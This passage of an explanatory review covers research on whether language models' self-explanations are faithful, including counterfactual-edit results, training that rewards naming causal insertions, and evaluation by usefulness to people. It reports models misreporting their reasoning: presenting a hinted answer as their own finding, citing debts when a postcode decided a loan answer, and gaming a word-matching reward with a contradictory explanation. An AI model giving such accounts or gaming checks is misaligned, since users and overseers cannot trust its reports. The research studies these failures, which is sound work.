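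The first two columns of results below are averages over both tasks and all ten models, and the last two are for one large model on film reviews.

| Prompt | Edits that changed the answer | Share of each edit on highlighted text | Qwen-2.5-32B: edits that changed the answer | Qwen-2.5-32B: share on highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 62% | 40% | 92.0% | 42.5% |
| Original answer kept in the conversation | 65% | 43% | 93.5% | 47.7% |
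| Words listed first | 63% | 46% | 82.4% | 60.2% |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking a model to list the words behind its answer before it edits the text makes the edits look more human and less faithful. This describes Qwen-2.5-32B well. Its edits moved towards the words people had highlighted, but they changed its answer less often. If its answer had depended only on the words it listed, changing them should have changed the answer, although the model may have changed too few of them.

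The pattern is less general than the conclusion suggests. Listing words first did worse on average than keeping the original answer in the conversation, but compared with the plain request, it made edits more faithful in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and less faithful in nine. Those nine include both tasks for every Qwen model with at least 14 billion parameters, while many smaller models benefited. Listing words first may help small models find relevant words, while large models may do better when they aren't tied to a list of plausible-looking words.

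### Rewarding an explanation for naming the cause

Developers could try to train models to give more faithful explanations. Ordinary training already has some effect on faithfulness, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the test. Mayne and colleagues found that OLMo-3's explanations generally became more useful for predicting its behaviour through the later stages of its training. One of those stages is direct preference optimization. In hint experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, the model tended to present a hinted answer as its own finding after that stage.

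Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward faithfulness directly in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and has to say whether Jordan wanted to help or to take the credit. The model answers that Jordan wanted to help, but switches to taking the credit when the researchers change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

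The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't. Otherwise the reward is 0. A model that mentions every inserted word, or none, earns the reward in only half of the training cases, because the insertion changed the answer in half of them.

Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters each. They trained some versions on insertions of random words such as "secretly", and others on insertions of remarks such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. If insertions change the answer in half of the cases, a model that mentions them in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others has a correlation of 0.6.

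| Insertion and model | Familiar datasets, before training | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion, Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Someone's opinion, Qwen 3 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Random word, Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word, Qwen 3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The models learned to disclose inserted opinions, and Qwen 3 continued to do so on new kinds of question. What they learned about inserted random words hardly carried over to new datasets, and training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The paper's text describes one exception, in which Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words. But the results table gives 0.178 for training on opinions and testing on random words, and only 0.057 for the case the text describes.

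In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this but still left the insertion out of their explanations, which suggests that identifying an influence when asked and mentioning it unprompted are different skills. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained likewise reported their weights when asked directly.

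The reward also has a loophole, because the software only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word. In one test case, the word "tutorially" in one of the options led Llama to switch to another option, which said that a man called Remy would want to make sure his directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would give directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the word, even though it contradicts the model's answer and doesn't identify the word as a cause of that answer. A person or another model would have to judge whether an explanation presents the word as a cause.

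Cheah and colleagues name other problems. Training also made the explanations shorter, probably because a shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant, but readers may miss useful context. Before training began, the researchers tested which insertions mattered, so the rewards may have continued to match the model's old decisions as training changed its answers. They suggest repeating this test throughout training.

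### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers should also judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They doubt that current tests can establish faithfulness. A model may change its answer when someone runs it again or removes a comma, and it may still answer from memory after someone deletes the relevant text. Mayne and colleagues reduced some of these problems by using real records and measuring how consistently two of the models answered.

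Herrewijnen and colleagues propose three uses for model-written explanations. A model could explain a technical analysis, such as a list of influential words, in language a non-expert understands. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. Several models could argue for different positions so that a group considers more of them before deciding. Researchers could test each use differently. For the second, they could compare doctors' accuracy, speed and confidence with and without the explanations.

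Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that people who act on an unfaithful explanation may do the wrong thing, and write that such an explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". They want usefulness to complement faithfulness, not replace it. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, so an explanation can make an error harder to notice.

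Their statement is too strong for some of the uses they recommend. If a model's explanation cites a patient's high potassium, a doctor can check the blood test whether or not the potassium influenced the model's diagnosis.

Someone who wants to change what a model does, not just predict it, needs to know what its answer depends on. In the earlier loan example, a model cited an applicant's debts when his postcode had decided its advice. He could spend a year paying off the debts, apply again and be turned down again. The debts were real and may have been a good reason to refuse, but the explanation was wrong about what would change the answer.

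Tests of usefulness need to include cases in which the model is wrong or its explanation is unfaithful. If explanations help doctors on the 90 cases out of 100 that a model gets right but mislead them on the other ten, the doctors' average accuracy could rise even though they have become worse at catching the model's mistakes.
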